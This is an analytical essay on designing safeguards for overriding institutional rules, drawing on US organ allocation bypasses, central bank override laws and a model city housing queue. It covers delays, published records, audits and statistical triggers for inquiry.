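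An expiry date does little to limit a measure if the same people can keep renewing it. OpenZeppelin's auditors found that a dishonest council could have frozen ZKsync indefinitely by repeating the freeze, and the developers changed the code to prevent this. Exceptions in the American heart transplant system have a similar weakness. A status 1 exception expires after seven days, but the hospital can extend it by submitting another request, which takes effect before review. The heart committee has considered limiting how long a patient can hold an exception.

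An official who can pause every payment, even for only a week, can demand bribes to let payments through. The institution should therefore limit the number of pauses as well as their length.

If a pause would do too much damage, the institution can grant relief that it can take back. Customs could release the disputed fruit against a deposit that covers the unpaid duty and the likely penalty, and keep the money if the review goes against the importer. Arbitrum's council likewise left the final decision open when it froze the stolen ether. But a board can cancel a patient's higher place on a transplant list only until the patient receives a heart. The designer should therefore ask whether the institution can undo both the relief and what it lets people do.

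A second body should then confirm the measure, and the measure should lapse if that body does nothing. Otherwise, anyone who benefits from the measure has a reason to delay the review. US transplant officials followed much of this pattern in 2025, when hospitals ran short of mechanical devices that support failing hearts in children. The board approved emergency guidance on exceptions for children who couldn't get a device. According to OPTN (2025), the guidance took effect on 12 June 2025 and would expire by 11 June 2026. The heart committee had to report to the board by 10 September on whether the shortage continued, and it recommended another check by 10 December. Public comment came after the guidance took effect. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, reported that a later board removed the guidance once the supply had stabilised.

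### Setting the length of the delay

The right delay depends on what a day of waiting costs, how quickly someone can detect abuse, and how much of the damage the institution can undo. It is worth adding another day as long as

*m* · *s* · *H*(1 − *r*) > *n* · *c*

Here *m* is the number of improper overrides a year, *s* is the share of them that people would catch and stop during the extra day, *H* is the harm each one does, and *r* is the share of that harm that the institution could repair later. The number of justified overrides a year is *n*, and *c* is the harm done by delaying each of them a day.

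Suppose an agency approves 28 justified overrides and six improper ones a year. Each improper override does $10,000 of permanent harm, each day of delay costs each honest applicant $100, and reviewers catch a fifth of the remaining improper overrides each day. The first day of delay then prevents $12,000 of harm and costs $2,800. Each later day prevents less harm because fewer improper overrides remain. By the eighth day, the cost exceeds the harm prevented, so the best delay is seven days. If the agency could recover half of the harm, the best delay would be four days. If nobody reviewed the cases during the wait, any delay would be a waste.

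The formula ignores the bribes that a delay deters, which is a reason to err toward a longer one. The delay must also give objectors time to investigate. If they need two days to learn of an override and another to file a complaint, a three-day delay is too short.

The answers lead to different procedures:

| | Waiting is cheap | Waiting is costly |
|---|---|---|
| **The institution can undo the override** | A short delay, with checks afterwards | Provisional relief at once, against a deposit where money is at stake |
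| **It can't undo the override** | A delay long enough for a full investigation | Advance review within hours by people on call |

Heart exceptions belong in the bottom right-hand box, but the American system treats them as if the institution could undo them.

When detection is slow, faster checks usually help more than a longer delay. In Madagascar, it took eight months to discover the withheld declarations, and no importer could have waited that long for a container. A daily comparison of lists would have found them within a few days, which some importers could have waited.

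## Recording and publishing overrides

A delay helps people object to an override only if they can find out that it happened and why, which requires a record. An institution keeps a record when officials write down each override. It checks the record when someone other than those officials compares the entries with the evidence and can act on the result. It publishes the record when outsiders, including the people who lost out, can read it.

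A record that nobody checks deters very little. In the bribery condition from the first section, the chance of detection is roughly

*d* = *k* · *c* · *a*

Here *k* is the share of improper overrides that the record describes truthfully enough for a reader to recognise them, *c* is the share of those that somebody reads, and *a* is the share of those read that the reader acts on. In the repair example, the contractor gained $1,500 after paying the bribe and faced a $50,000 penalty, so the bribe stopped being profitable once *d* reached 3%. If the record reveals 80% of improper overrides and a reviewer reads half of those and acts on a tenth of the ones they read, *d* is 4% and the bribe is unprofitable. If the reviewer acts on only one in 200 of the ones they read, *d* is 0.2% and the expected penalty is $100.

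American transplant officials acted on fewer than one in 200 of the cases they reviewed in which patients on a waiting list were skipped, according to The New York Times' *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025). Most of these cases probably didn't involve bribery, but the system shows that even a large, detailed record can achieve little.

### How a kidney leaves the ranked list

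In the United States, about 55 non-profit groups called organ procurement organisations recover organs from people who have died. Software ranks the compatible patients for each donor's kidneys, mainly by how long they have waited. The organisation must offer each kidney to the patients' hospitals in ranked order until one accepts. Hospitals often refuse, for example because the donor was old.

The override usually takes the form of an "open offer". Staff stop working down the list, choose a hospital and let it give the kidney to any of its patients. They then enter a code for the patients they passed over. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* lists five codes that can mark such a bypass:

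- 861, an operational reason at the procurement organisation
- 862, the donor's medical urgency
- 863 and 887, an attempt at expedited placement
- 799, "Other (specify)", with a free-text explanation

Bypassing rose from about 1% for all organs in 2019 to about 18% in 2024, according to Wilkerson (2025) in *AOOS Workgroup Update*.

The codes give little information about why patients were bypassed. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, found that 91% of the roughly 15 million entries for bypassed kidney patients from 2020 to 2024 used code 863. That code means the patient got no offer because staff were trying to place the kidney quickly. A reviewer can't tell from it whether the kidney was deteriorating, the staff were busy or a hospital had asked for a favour.

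### Two kidneys from one donor

Procurement organisations defend bypassing mainly by arguing that some kidneys are hard to place. Simply comparing bypassed kidneys with others can't test this, because the standard quality score misses much of what surgeons care about. Yu and colleagues got round this problem by using the fact that most donors give two kidneys.

A study of all 92,258 kidneys transplanted from 2020 to 2024 found 8,544 donors with at least one kidney placed out of waiting-list order. For 4,313 of those donors, the organisation placing the kidneys followed the list for one and departed from it for the other. Because both kidneys came from the same donor, the donor's age, medical history and cause of death were the same for each. If the donor's health had made the organs hard to place, the kidney offered in order should have been hard to place too. But a hospital typically accepted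 that kidney for the ninth patient on the list.

Over the same five years bypassing became much more common and began much earlier:

| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys transplanted out of order | 328 | 4,595 |
| Median list position of the first bypass | 466 | 29 |
| Donors with one kidney placed in order and one out of order | 97 | 1,698 |

In 2024, 4,595 kidneys were placed out of sequence, making up 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors. When one of a donor's kidneys was placed in sequence and the other out of sequence, staff had typically made offers to only ten hospitals before the first bypass.

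Only 14% of the bypassed kidneys in these pairs went to the hospital that had just accepted the donor's other kidney, though that hospital was an obvious candidate. The bypassed kidneys also travelled further (a median of 164 nautical miles, against 122) and spent longer outside the body (24 hours, against 19), which is hard to explain if the aim was speed.

Some of these cases have innocent explanations. It may be that only one of the two kidneys was damaged, which the national data don't record. A hospital that accepts one doubtful kidney may not want to take the same risk twice. Right kidneys also have a shorter vein, which makes the surgery more awkward, and 58% of the bypassed kidneys in the pairs were right kidneys, compared with about 50% if the side made no difference. The surplus of right kidneys equals about 15% of the pairs, so the shorter vein seems to explain a minority of the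 bypasses.

The comparison also covers only donors who had one kidney placed in order and the other out of order. These donors supplied 37% of the kidneys placed out of order in 2024. Donors whose kidneys were both placed out of order supplied more than half. Those kidneys had somewhat worse quality scores, so the claim that they were hard to place may be true more often.

### Who received the bypassed kidneys

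The two kidneys in each pair went to noticeably different groups of patients:

| Recipients | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Privately insured | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Received the kidney before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median time on dialysis, among those who had started | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |

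Some of these differences would arise without any favouritism. The list puts people who have waited longest near the top, so a kidney that goes to the 462nd patient, the median for the bypassed kidneys, will tend to reach someone with less time on dialysis. If race and insurance are related to waiting time, recipients will differ in those as well. The table therefore shows what patients near the top lost when staff departed from the list order, but not that anyone chose recipients by race or insurance.

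The pattern also varies between hospitals. In *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation Since Implementation of Kidney*, Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) compared 89 recipients of kidneys allocated out of sequence at the University of Wisconsin with 409 other recipients. The out-of-sequence recipients had waited about 400 days less on average, but the two groups did not differ in race or sex. With only 89 patients in the out-of-sequence group, the study could have missed a modest difference in either.

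Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the patients or their new kidneys survived. Bypassing therefore did no visible harm to the recipients, but it also gave no medical benefit that could justify passing over people who had waited longer.

### Whether bypassing saves kidneys

The strongest defence of bypassing is that the kidney would otherwise have gone to nobody. The organisations' trade association, AOPO (2025), calls the practice a "rescue pathway" and says federal rules press organisations to recover every possible organ while hospitals grow more cautious about accepting them. In 2023, 8,570 recovered kidneys went unused after an average of about 3,060 offers each. According to AOPO, hospitals had declined the average rescued kidney more than 200 times.

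A few kidneys with thousands of refusals can raise that average without affecting the median, so it is compatible with a median first bypass at position 29. Refusals are also counted per patient, so one hospital with 40 patients near the top of the list can refuse a kidney 40 times. The median describes the typical case better. In 2024, staff started bypassing three-quarters of the kidneys before position 89. The New York Times also found that 37% of the kidneys placed outside the normal process that year had above-average quality scores.

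Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025), a law firm's summary of a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reports that bypassing grew from 2% to 16% of kidney transplants between 2020 and 2023, while the proportion of discarded kidneys rose by 6.8%. If organisations recovered more kidneys from older and sicker donors, both would have risen even if every bypass had saved a kidney, though critics take the figures as evidence that bypassing saves few organs. OPTN cites research finding that the organisations that bypassed most also handled more low-quality kidneys, which fits the donor explanation.

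A fair test would take kidneys that had reached a set number of hours or refusals, offer a random half of them out of list order, and compare how many in each half went unused. Without such a test, the evidence doesn't show that bypassing prevents waste in general. The pairs do show that staff often bypassed patients when little about the donor gave them reason to.

The legal basis for leaving the list was also unclear. A federal regulation lets a transplant hospital give an organ to a different patient if the organ would otherwise go to waste. The US health department has told OPTN that this covers hospitals only and gives procurement organisations no authority to make offers out of order. But the department's Medicare agency, which can close down poorly performing procurement organisations, had told them that the limits of the allocation system did not excuse a failure to place a usable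 organ. Staff had a strong reason to leave the list but no agreed set of permitted grounds for doing so.

### What the record left out

The set of codes was incomplete, and even a complete set would have been hard to interpret. Researchers use the term *nonstandard coding* for bypasses that staff recorded under the wrong heading. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* examined all US kidney transplants from deceased donors from 2021 to 2023 and concluded that such entries hide some out-of-sequence allocation. The later paired-kidney data give an idea of the scale. Yu and colleagues searched the free text under code 799 for phrases such as "open offer" and found more than a million entries that a count of the dedicated codes alone would have missed, or 7% of all the bypass entries they counted.

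Current or former employees at 14 organisations told The New York Times how staff obscured open offers. Many said they phoned doctors directly, so the central system had no details. Several recorded an open offer only if it succeeded, which made the practice look more effective than it was. Others always entered "time constraints", even when that was false.

Staff could also change entries later. HRSA (2025), the transplant network's federal overseer, reported that when a hospital accepted a kidney for one patient and then gave it to another, the procurement organisation typically changed the first patient's "yes" to a "no". The final record then showed a refusal that had never happened. HRSA also found "yes" and "no" answers that had later been changed to bypasses. Because the final data contain only the latest answer for each patient, the agency concluded that they do not reliably show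 what happened. It learned of the practice from Mid-America Transplant, a procurement organisation that had raised it with OPTN.

Organisations have 30 days to complete the record, and OPTN acknowledged that it therefore lacks reliable times for the events around an organ's recovery. A reviewer who can't establish when staff made each offer can't check a claim of "time constraints".

Hospitals had no better information. Parajuli and colleagues found no standard explanation of why any of their own hospital's 89 kidneys had left the list.

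Review of the bypasses was also weak. OPTN's contractor and a peer-review committee had once examined each one, but by 2024 there were too many to examine closely. The committee took no action in more than 99.5% of the cases it reviewed, and in five years it never went beyond a notice of noncompliance, its mildest measure. Its members were unpaid volunteers, mostly transplant doctors and procurement officials, who found it hard to determine a colleague's motives from the file.

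### The 2025 directive and the dashboard

On 21 February 2025, shortly before the newspaper published its investigation, the government directed OPTN to plan a response. The plan had to include an audit of the "Other, specify" code, more precise codes, a definition of what counts as an offer, a way to enforce the rules, and a public tool showing how often patients lose offers through bypassing. OPTN estimated that the public tool would take up to 16 weeks, the new codes 14 to 19 months, and the new rules on offers and permitted bypasses 19 to 36 months.

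HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* announced a public website that tracks the bypassing of patients on transplant waiting lists, by organisation and over time. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reported that the website went online in late August 2025 and at that point showed that 15.2% of all organ allocations in June were out of order.

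Bypassing has since fallen. A later New York Times article, quoted on the web page *Good news for the weekend?*, reported that patients had been skipped in about 9% of transplants in recent months, down from nearly 20% in 2024. In April 2026 the OPTN board heard that early data also showed a reduction since 2025, and that closer oversight seemed to have changed behaviour.

The dashboard can't have started the decline, because the June figure was already lower than the previous year's before the website existed. The directive, the newspaper's investigation and the threat of sanctions all came earlier. Some of the fall may also come from relabelling, since the official definition identifies a bypass by its code and an organisation can improve its figure by entering a different one. Yu and colleagues describe a kind of open offer in which hospitals enter refusals for the patients they skip,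 and no one can identify these cases in the national data. A reviewer checking whether the improvement is real should also look at how far down the list the recipients were, because relabelling doesn't change that.

If bypassing had been saving many kidneys, the share of recovered kidneys that went unused should have risen as bypassing declined. The number of discards alone would not settle the question, because kidney donations also fell (Axios, *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny*, 2026), leaving fewer kidneys to discard.

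HRSA has meanwhile ended the monthly review of individual cases. Its *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* explains that these reviews had led to no meaningful action and that the dashboard and a monthly report on each organisation now replace them. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* usefully shows each hospital's share of an organisation's bypassed organs next to its share of all the organisation's organs. A hospital that receives 5% of all organs but 30% of the bypassed ones would stand out, much as the favoured inspectors did in Madagascar.

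But statistics can only help a reviewer decide where to look. If an organisation bypasses patients for 10% of its kidneys, all of those decisions might be justified, or none, so someone still has to read the files. The monthly reports are also not public, because an organisation may handle so few organs of one kind that readers could identify a patient.

### Overrides that a minister must announce

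A procurement worker can bypass a patient by choosing a code from a menu. At the opposite extreme, some laws require a senior politician to make an override openly and answer for it in parliament. The best-known examples involve central banks. In Britain and Australia, the central bank normally sets interest rates without instructions from the government, but the law allows the government to overrule it.

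| | Britain: section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 | Australia: section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Treasury, after consulting the bank's governor | The Governor-General, on ministers' advice, after a recommendation from the treasurer |
| When | The public interest and extreme economic circumstances require it | The treasurer and the bank's board have tried and failed to agree |
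| Notice | The Treasury must lay the order before Parliament after making it | The treasurer must give both houses the order, the government's reasons and the board's own statement within 15 sitting days |
| Time limit | The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it, and after three months in any case | The section sets no fixed limit |

The British time limit is the stronger of the two. A chancellor who wanted to hold down interest rates for a year would have to make several orders and defend each one. But the 28 days exclude longer parliamentary breaks, so an order made just before the summer recess could run for most of its three months without a vote.

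The Australian law produces a better record of overrides than the kidney system does. The treasurer must publish the views of the board that the government overruled, so readers get both sides of the dispute. In the kidney system, only the organisation that departs from the list records the reason, and the record includes nothing from the hospitals and patients it passed over. However, Australia's deadline of 15 sitting days can stretch to two months or more.

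No British government used section 19 in its first 25 years, a period that included the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. No Australian government had used section 11 by 2023, when an independent review of the Reserve Bank reported. The review recommended abolishing the power to strengthen the bank's independence, and the government introduced a bill to do so. Opponents, including former treasurers and former bank governors, argued that an elected government should keep the final responsibility. The government gave way, and the reform Parliament passed in November 2024 kept the power.

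### What it means that nobody has used the power

Publicity may have deterred every government that might have misused the power, but at least three other explanations also fit the record.

The government may have agreed with the bank. In 2008 and 2020, both wanted very low interest rates, so neither crisis tested whether the British law restrains anyone.

The bank may have given way in advance to avoid an override, as the central banker does in Lohmann's model. An override power can affect every decision in a crisis even if it is never used.

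The government may also have had easier ways to influence the bank. The British chancellor sets the inflation target and has a large say in who sits on the committee that decides interest rates. In Australia, Paul Keating once boasted as treasurer that he had the Reserve Bank in his pocket. A minister with that much influence would not need a formal order. The same problem arose at Madagascar's port, where the formal power to reassign inspectors accounted for little of the manipulation.

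Cases are informative when someone had a strong reason to use the power and still did not. In September 2024, Australia's treasurer, Jim Chalmers, said that interest rates were "smashing the economy", and the Greens demanded that he use section 11 to cut rates in return for their votes on the Reserve Bank bill. Chalmers refused. The law would have required him to publish an order under his government's name next to the board's objections, and that prospect may have helped him refuse. He may also have refused because he believed in the bank's independence, and a single case can't rule that out.

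An institution can learn more about its override power if it records requests as well as overrides. Ten refused requests in a year would suggest that the procedure is limiting overrides. If there were no requests, the rule might be working well, or people might be bypassing the procedure.

Few institutions could ask a minister to sign each exception. OPTN's software, for example, produces a new list of patients about 200 times a day. But a smaller institution, or one that makes only a few large exceptions, could copy three features of these laws: a named senior person takes responsibility, the overruled side publishes its own account, and the override lapses unless a second body approves it.

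### Does publishing reasons teach people to game the rule?

Officials often object that a published log would show applicants how to get an override. If a housing agency reports that it moved a family up the waiting list because of a letter about a child's asthma, other families may look for doctors who will write similar letters.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that this danger is real but narrower than officials claim. They hold that disclosure adds seriously to gaming only if all four of these conditions are met:

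1. The decision relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the institution really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they would gain.
4. The change makes them look more eligible without making them more eligible.

The asthma letter can meet all four conditions. The agency wants to know how ill the child is but relies on a letter, which a family can easily obtain without any change in the child's health. Other reasons fail at least one condition. If the log shows that the agency used the tax office's figure to correct a wrongly recorded income, readers can't use that information to cheat, because applicants can't change the tax office's records. If it shows that a tenant moved up after paying off rent arrears, other tenants may pay off theirs, which the agency should welcome.

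The designer can therefore check each permitted ground against the four conditions. If a ground meets all four, the first remedy is to require better evidence, such as an examination by a doctor the agency chooses. Keeping the grounds secret is a poor substitute, because lawyers and consultants who handle many applications will work out what succeeds. Secrecy may then favor applicants who can pay for advice.

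Cofone and Strandburg also warn that institutions have their own reasons to prefer secrecy, since it can hide bias, error and neglect. In the kidney system, a patient who read the bypass codes could not have used them to gain years of waiting time. Patients did not have this information, but the hospitals that might have exploited it already did. Some hospitals courted procurement officials to get open offers, and one doctor told The New York Times that his hospital had agreed to take lower-quality organs.

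Officials can also learn from published reasons which excuses work. Suppose a log shows that reviewers accept every bypass of the waiting list when a kidney has spent 12 hours outside the body. Staff who want to make an open offer then need only work slowly until 12 hours have passed. Several organisations set their own time limits. Mid-America Transplant first required open offers after 12 hours, then lowered the limit to eight and finally six, although kidneys can last up to 48 hours on a pump. Its head defended the limits as a response to national rules that had slowed placement. Reviewers can guard against deliberate delay by checking when staff made each offer as well as how long the kidney had been outside the body.

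The four conditions come from legal and economic reasoning, and Cofone and Strandburg don't test them in an experiment. They also cite research on Uber drivers who used online forums to find and share loopholes, which the company then had to keep closing. Some loss from disclosure is therefore likely. Cofone and Strandburg propose giving different readers different information. Anyone could see error rates and how results differ between groups, because these don't help an applicant cheat. An auditor could see everything, and a person affected by a decision could see the reasons in their own case.

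### What to record

The following fields would have exposed most of the problems in the kidney record. They build on the form that federal judges complete when they sentence outside the guidelines.

| Field | What a reader can check | Who sees it, apart from the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Time of each step, set by the software, with all earlier entries preserved | Whether anyone rewrote the history | The people affected |
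| The rule's version, inputs and result, and the result after the override | How large the favour was | The people affected |
| The ground, from a closed list, with the evidence for it | Whether the facts support the ground | The public sees the ground, and the people affected see the evidence |
| Who asked for the override and who decided on it | Whether the same people keep appearing together | The public sees who decided |
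| Who benefited, including any organisation | Favouritism | The public sees the category of beneficiary and the organisation |
| Who lost a place or an offer, and when the institution told them | Whether anyone was able to object | Each person sees their own entry |
| Requests refused, attempts that failed and the final outcome | Whether overrides achieve their purpose | The public sees totals |
| The reviewer's finding and what followed | Whether checking has consequences | The public sees totals |

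Where a panel decides, the public entry can name the panel and leave out the members' individual votes, which may need to stay secret.

The software should block an override until an official has entered the ground for it. "Other" can remain an option, but each use should go straight to a reviewer, and a phrase that keeps recurring under it should become a ground of its own or go on a list of forbidden grounds. In January 2026 an OPTN working group proposed something similar for organ offers. An offer would count only if staff sent it electronically, with a time stamp, for a specific donor and patient, so a phone call to a favoured surgeon would no longer qualify.

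The version of the rule matters because institutions change their rules. In October 2024, OPTN stopped using the donor's race and hepatitis C status in its kidney quality score (*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, 2026). The same kidney could therefore score differently before and after the change, and a reviewer who ignored this might think the kidneys for which staff bypassed patients had become better or worse.

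Without records of failed attempts, every override looks successful. HRSA similarly warns in its sample report that the data omit organs no hospital accepted, so they understate how many went unused.

### Who has to read it

The people who lose by an override have the strongest reason to read about it. In 2024, Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan, was first on the regular list for a well-matched kidney. A procurement organisation instead made an open offer of the kidney to an Illinois hospital, which transplanted it into a man 3,557 places further down the list. Marcus's mother learned the full story months later from a journalist. Most skipped patients never find out. An institution should notify the people who lost by an override or, where a notice might only cause distress, someone who acts for them, such as their doctor.

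Those people can judge only their own case, so an auditor has to examine cases across the whole system. The auditor should not work for the office that grants overrides, or belong to a profession whose members depend on each other for favours. Reading every case may be impossible, since bypassing at the 2024 rate meant about 8,000 organs a year, or 22 a day, but a random sample is enough to catch frequent offenders. If the auditor reads 5% of cases, the chance of missing every improper bypass is only 0.6% for an organisation with 100 of them, but 60% for one with ten. The auditor should therefore read a larger share of the most valuable overrides and of those that repeatedly favour the same beneficiary.

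Researchers and journalists are useful readers of override records because nobody inside the system can tell them to stop looking. The paired-kidney study and the newspaper's analysis both relied on national data that outsiders could obtain. To protect patients, an institution can combine several months or several kinds of organ until each group is large enough to make individuals hard to identify, and give approved researchers the detailed file under a confidentiality agreement.

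Staff need a way to report false entries, since they may be the only ones who know that a recorded reason such as "time constraints" was untrue. By January 2026, anyone in the transplant community could report misconduct anonymously to the government, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

Finally, the auditor needs a deadline for each finding, the power to impose a penalty, and a reviewer of their own. An auditor who closes 995 of 1,000 files without action may be right every time, and a second person can check this by re-reading a random sample of the closed files without seeing the auditor's decisions.

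## Combining the safeguards and checking that they hold

Appeals, panels, delays and logs all take time or reduce the number of errors corrected, and a safeguard that works well alone may add little once another is in place. In an invented example for comparing combinations, a city allocates 10,000 homes a year by a points rule and gets 200 of the decisions wrong. Another 500 applicants have too few points but would pay for an override. One official in ten is corruptible, and an official who looks at a wrong decision has an 80% chance of recognising the error.

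### Four designs for one city

If any of ten officials may override the rule, an applicant with money can ask each of them in turn. The attempt fails only if all ten are honest, and the probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, about 325 of the 500 attempts succeed, while the officials correct 160 errors.

The city could instead allow overrides only on appeal and have software pick one reviewer at random for each case. A payer then has a 10% chance of getting a corruptible reviewer, so 50 attempts succeed. But only 60% of the wronged households appeal, so the reviewers see 120 of the 200 errors and correct 96.

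Suppose appeals go to a panel that needs five of seven votes, with a 2% chance that one patron controls the whole panel. About 10 improper attempts then succeed. Based on the calculation for independent reviewers, the panel corrects 85% of the errors it hears, or 102 errors.

Finally, the city could publish each override in a log and delay when it takes effect. Suppose this deters 60% of the payers but loses a tenth of the corrections, because some households give up or take a worse flat while they wait. About 4 of the remaining 200 attempts succeed, and the panel corrects 92 errors.

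| Design | Improper attempts | Improper overrides | Commitment kept | Errors corrected | Corrections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 500 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Any of ten officials | 500 | 325 | 35% | 160 | 80% |
| Appeal to one random reviewer | 500 | 50 | 90% | 96 | 48% |
| Appeal to five of seven | 500 | 10 | 98% | 102 | 51% |
| Five of seven, with delay and log | 200 | 4 | 98% | 92 | 46% |

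The "commitment kept" measure stays at 98% in the last row, even though improper overrides fall by more than half, because it counts only the attempts that people make.

In a housing queue, an improper override and an uncorrected error do similar harm, since either one leaves a household without a home it should have had. Together, they harm 200 households with no overrides, 365 with open discretion, 154 with a single reviewer, 108 with the panel, and 112 with the panel, delay and log. Open discretion corrects the most errors but harms more households than allowing no overrides.

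### How the safeguards affect each other

The change from open discretion to a single reviewer combines two reforms: reviewers are drawn at random, and households must appeal to get a decision corrected. The random draw accounts for the whole fall in improper overrides. If applicants could choose their reviewer, about 325 attempts would succeed again, so the city has to protect the draw, as the customs service in Madagascar should have protected the assignment of inspectors. The appeal requirement accounts for the lost corrections, because 80 of the wronged households never file.

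The city can recover many of those corrections by letting staff who notice an error file a challenge for the household. If staff noticed 80% of the 80 errors, the panel would hear 64 more cases and correct about 55 of them, which would bring its total to 157. Bribing an official to file a challenge would achieve little, because the person paying the bribe can already file one and the panel still decides.

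The next table varies two of the assumptions. Each cell gives improper overrides first and corrected errors second.

| | One random reviewer | Five of seven | Five of seven, with delay and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 50 / 96 | 10 / 102 | 4 / 92 |
| 10% chance that a patron controls the panel | 50 / 96 | 50 / 102 | 20 / 92 |
| 90% of wronged households appeal | 50 / 144 | 10 / 153 | 4 / 138 |

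With a 10% chance of common capture, the panel stops no more improper overrides than a single reviewer, although seven people have to read every file. The comparison favors the single reviewer, because a minister who controls the panel's appointments might also control the list of reviewers. If the chance of that were also 10%, about 95 attempts would succeed with a single reviewer.

The delay and the log are more useful when the panel is less trustworthy. At 2% capture, they prevent 6 improper overrides but lose 10 corrections, so they do more harm than good unless an improper override is at least 1.7 times as harmful as an uncorrected error. At 10% capture, they prevent 30 improper overrides and still lose only 10 corrections. A city that trusts its panel could keep the log and drop the delay if the delay causes most of the lost corrections.

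Raising the appeal rate from 60% to 90% adds 51 corrections, more than any change to the panel could. At the lower rate, even a panel that recognised every error would correct only 120 errors. The city should therefore spend money on helping people appeal before it spends more on improving the panel.

### What the example leaves out

The example ignores honest mistakes by reviewers, which a panel also reduces. If 1,000 households appealed in good faith against correct decisions and each reviewer wrongly accepted 10% of such appeals, a single reviewer for each case would overturn about 100 correct decisions. The panel would overturn fewer than one if its members erred independently, or about 20 if one file in 50 misled every member. The panel may therefore be worth having even where it gives little protection against bribery.

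The averages also don't show when improper overrides would occur. If a patron's control of the panel lasts a year, the panel will grant all 500 improper requests in one year out of 50 and almost none in the others, rather than ten every year.

The example holds the number of attempts at 500 until the delay and log are added. But an applicant with only a 2% chance of success has little reason to pay a bribe in advance, so the example understates how much an honest panel deters attempts. Once people hear that a panel takes bribes, however, more than 500 may try.

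Finally, payers may bypass the appeal system. If a clerk can add points to a file and sells 30 such changes a year, improper allocations under the most protected design rise from 4 to 34, even though the panel, the delay and the log all work as intended.

### Deciding a sample of cases again

The city can't observe its capture rate, so it needs evidence from its decisions. One method is blind re-decision, in which an auditor draws a random sample of overrides, removes the outcome and the names of the applicant and reviewers, and asks an outsider to decide each case from the original evidence.

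If a share *p* of overrides is improper, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. At *p* = 3% this is just under 5%, so an auditor who finds no improper case in 100 can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 3%. When a sample contains no improper cases, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so reducing it to 1% takes about 300 cases. One improper case in 100 raises the limit to about 4.7%.

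A limit of 3% can still allow many improper overrides. If it applied to the 4,595 American kidneys allocated out of order in 2024, it would allow up to 138. The city has an easier task, because its most protected design produces only 96 overrides a year and the auditor can have all of them decided again.

The calculation assumes that the second reader recognises every improper case. If the reader recognises only half, a clean sample of 100 leaves an upper limit of about 6%. A forged medical letter may convince the second reader as easily as it convinced the panel, so in some cases the auditor should check the evidence at its source, for example by phoning the hospital.

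Honest people will disagree about some files. To learn how often, the auditor can give the same files to two outsiders and compare their answers. If the outsiders disagree with each other on 8% of cases, an 8% disagreement with the panel is not evidence of corruption. The auditor should also include refused requests in the sample, without telling the outsiders which ones were refused. If the outsiders would have granted many of them, either the panel is missing real errors or someone has bought enough votes to block corrections.

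To measure corrections kept, the auditor needs a larger sample, drawn from all the rule's decisions before any appeal. Suppose the auditor re-examines 500 of the year's 10,000 decisions and finds 10 errors. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0% to 3.6%, or about 100 to 365 errors a year. If the panel corrected 92 errors, the city couldn't tell whether that was almost all of them or a quarter. Re-examining 2,000 decisions and finding 40 errors would narrow the range to roughly 145 to 270 errors a year.

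### Comparing reviewers who hear random cases

When software assigns appeals at random, every reviewer gets a similar mix, so differences in how often they grant overrides should mostly be luck. Suppose ten reviewers each hear 100 appeals a year and grant 20% on average. Most will grant between 12 and 28. A reviewer with the same standards as the others has only about a 0.3% chance of granting 32 or more, so the chance that at least one of the ten does so by luck in a given year is about 3%.

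This comparison catches a reviewer who sells many overrides but not one who sells a few. Someone who sells five a year will grant about 25 a year instead of 20, which is well within the normal range. After four years the total would be about 100 instead of 80, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The city should therefore keep running totals instead of resetting them each January.

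A high rate may only mean that the reviewer tends to be lenient with everyone. A bribed reviewer will favour whoever pays, so the next step is to check whether particular housing agents do unusually well with this reviewer, much as the customs test looked for brokers and inspectors who met too often.

Comparing panel members can't reveal a patron who controls all of them, because their votes will move together. This kind of common capture is the main remaining risk in both panel designs, so the outside readers matter more for these panels than the statistics on individual reviewers.

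### When a figure should start an inquiry

The monthly monitoring reports on American organ procurement organisations show how a regulator can present such comparisons. In HRSA's sample report, a fictional organisation placed 18.2% of its organs out of order, against a national median of 15.5%, and ranked 21st of 55. It placed 10 of its 98 hearts out of order (10.2%), against a median of 4.9%.

A rate twice the median is weak evidence when it comes from only 98 hearts. An organisation whose true rate was 4.9% would reach ten or more about 2% of the time, so one such result among 55 organisations of that size would not be surprising. The sample report deals with small numbers partly by showing a rolling average that gives recent months more weight.

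Comparing organisations with the median also fails when they all change together. As the national rate of skipping patients rose after 2019, an organisation could stay near the median while skipping patients far more often than before. An institution therefore needs some fixed limits as well as relative ones. The following would be reasonable starting points for the city, which could adjust them after a year based on the false alarms and missed cases.

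| What the auditor sees | Trigger | First step |
|---|---|---|
| An override with no permitted ground | One clear case | Read all of that year's overrides by the same reviewers |
| A reviewer who grants far more or fewer requests than colleagues | A gap that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 | Give that reviewer's files to a second reader |
| A jump in the total number of overrides | Twice the usual quarterly number | Have outsiders decide all of that quarter's cases again |
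| A fall in appeals | A third fewer than last year, with no fall in errors | Ask households that didn't appeal why not |
| One ground that keeps recurring | A fifth of all overrides | Consider changing the rule |

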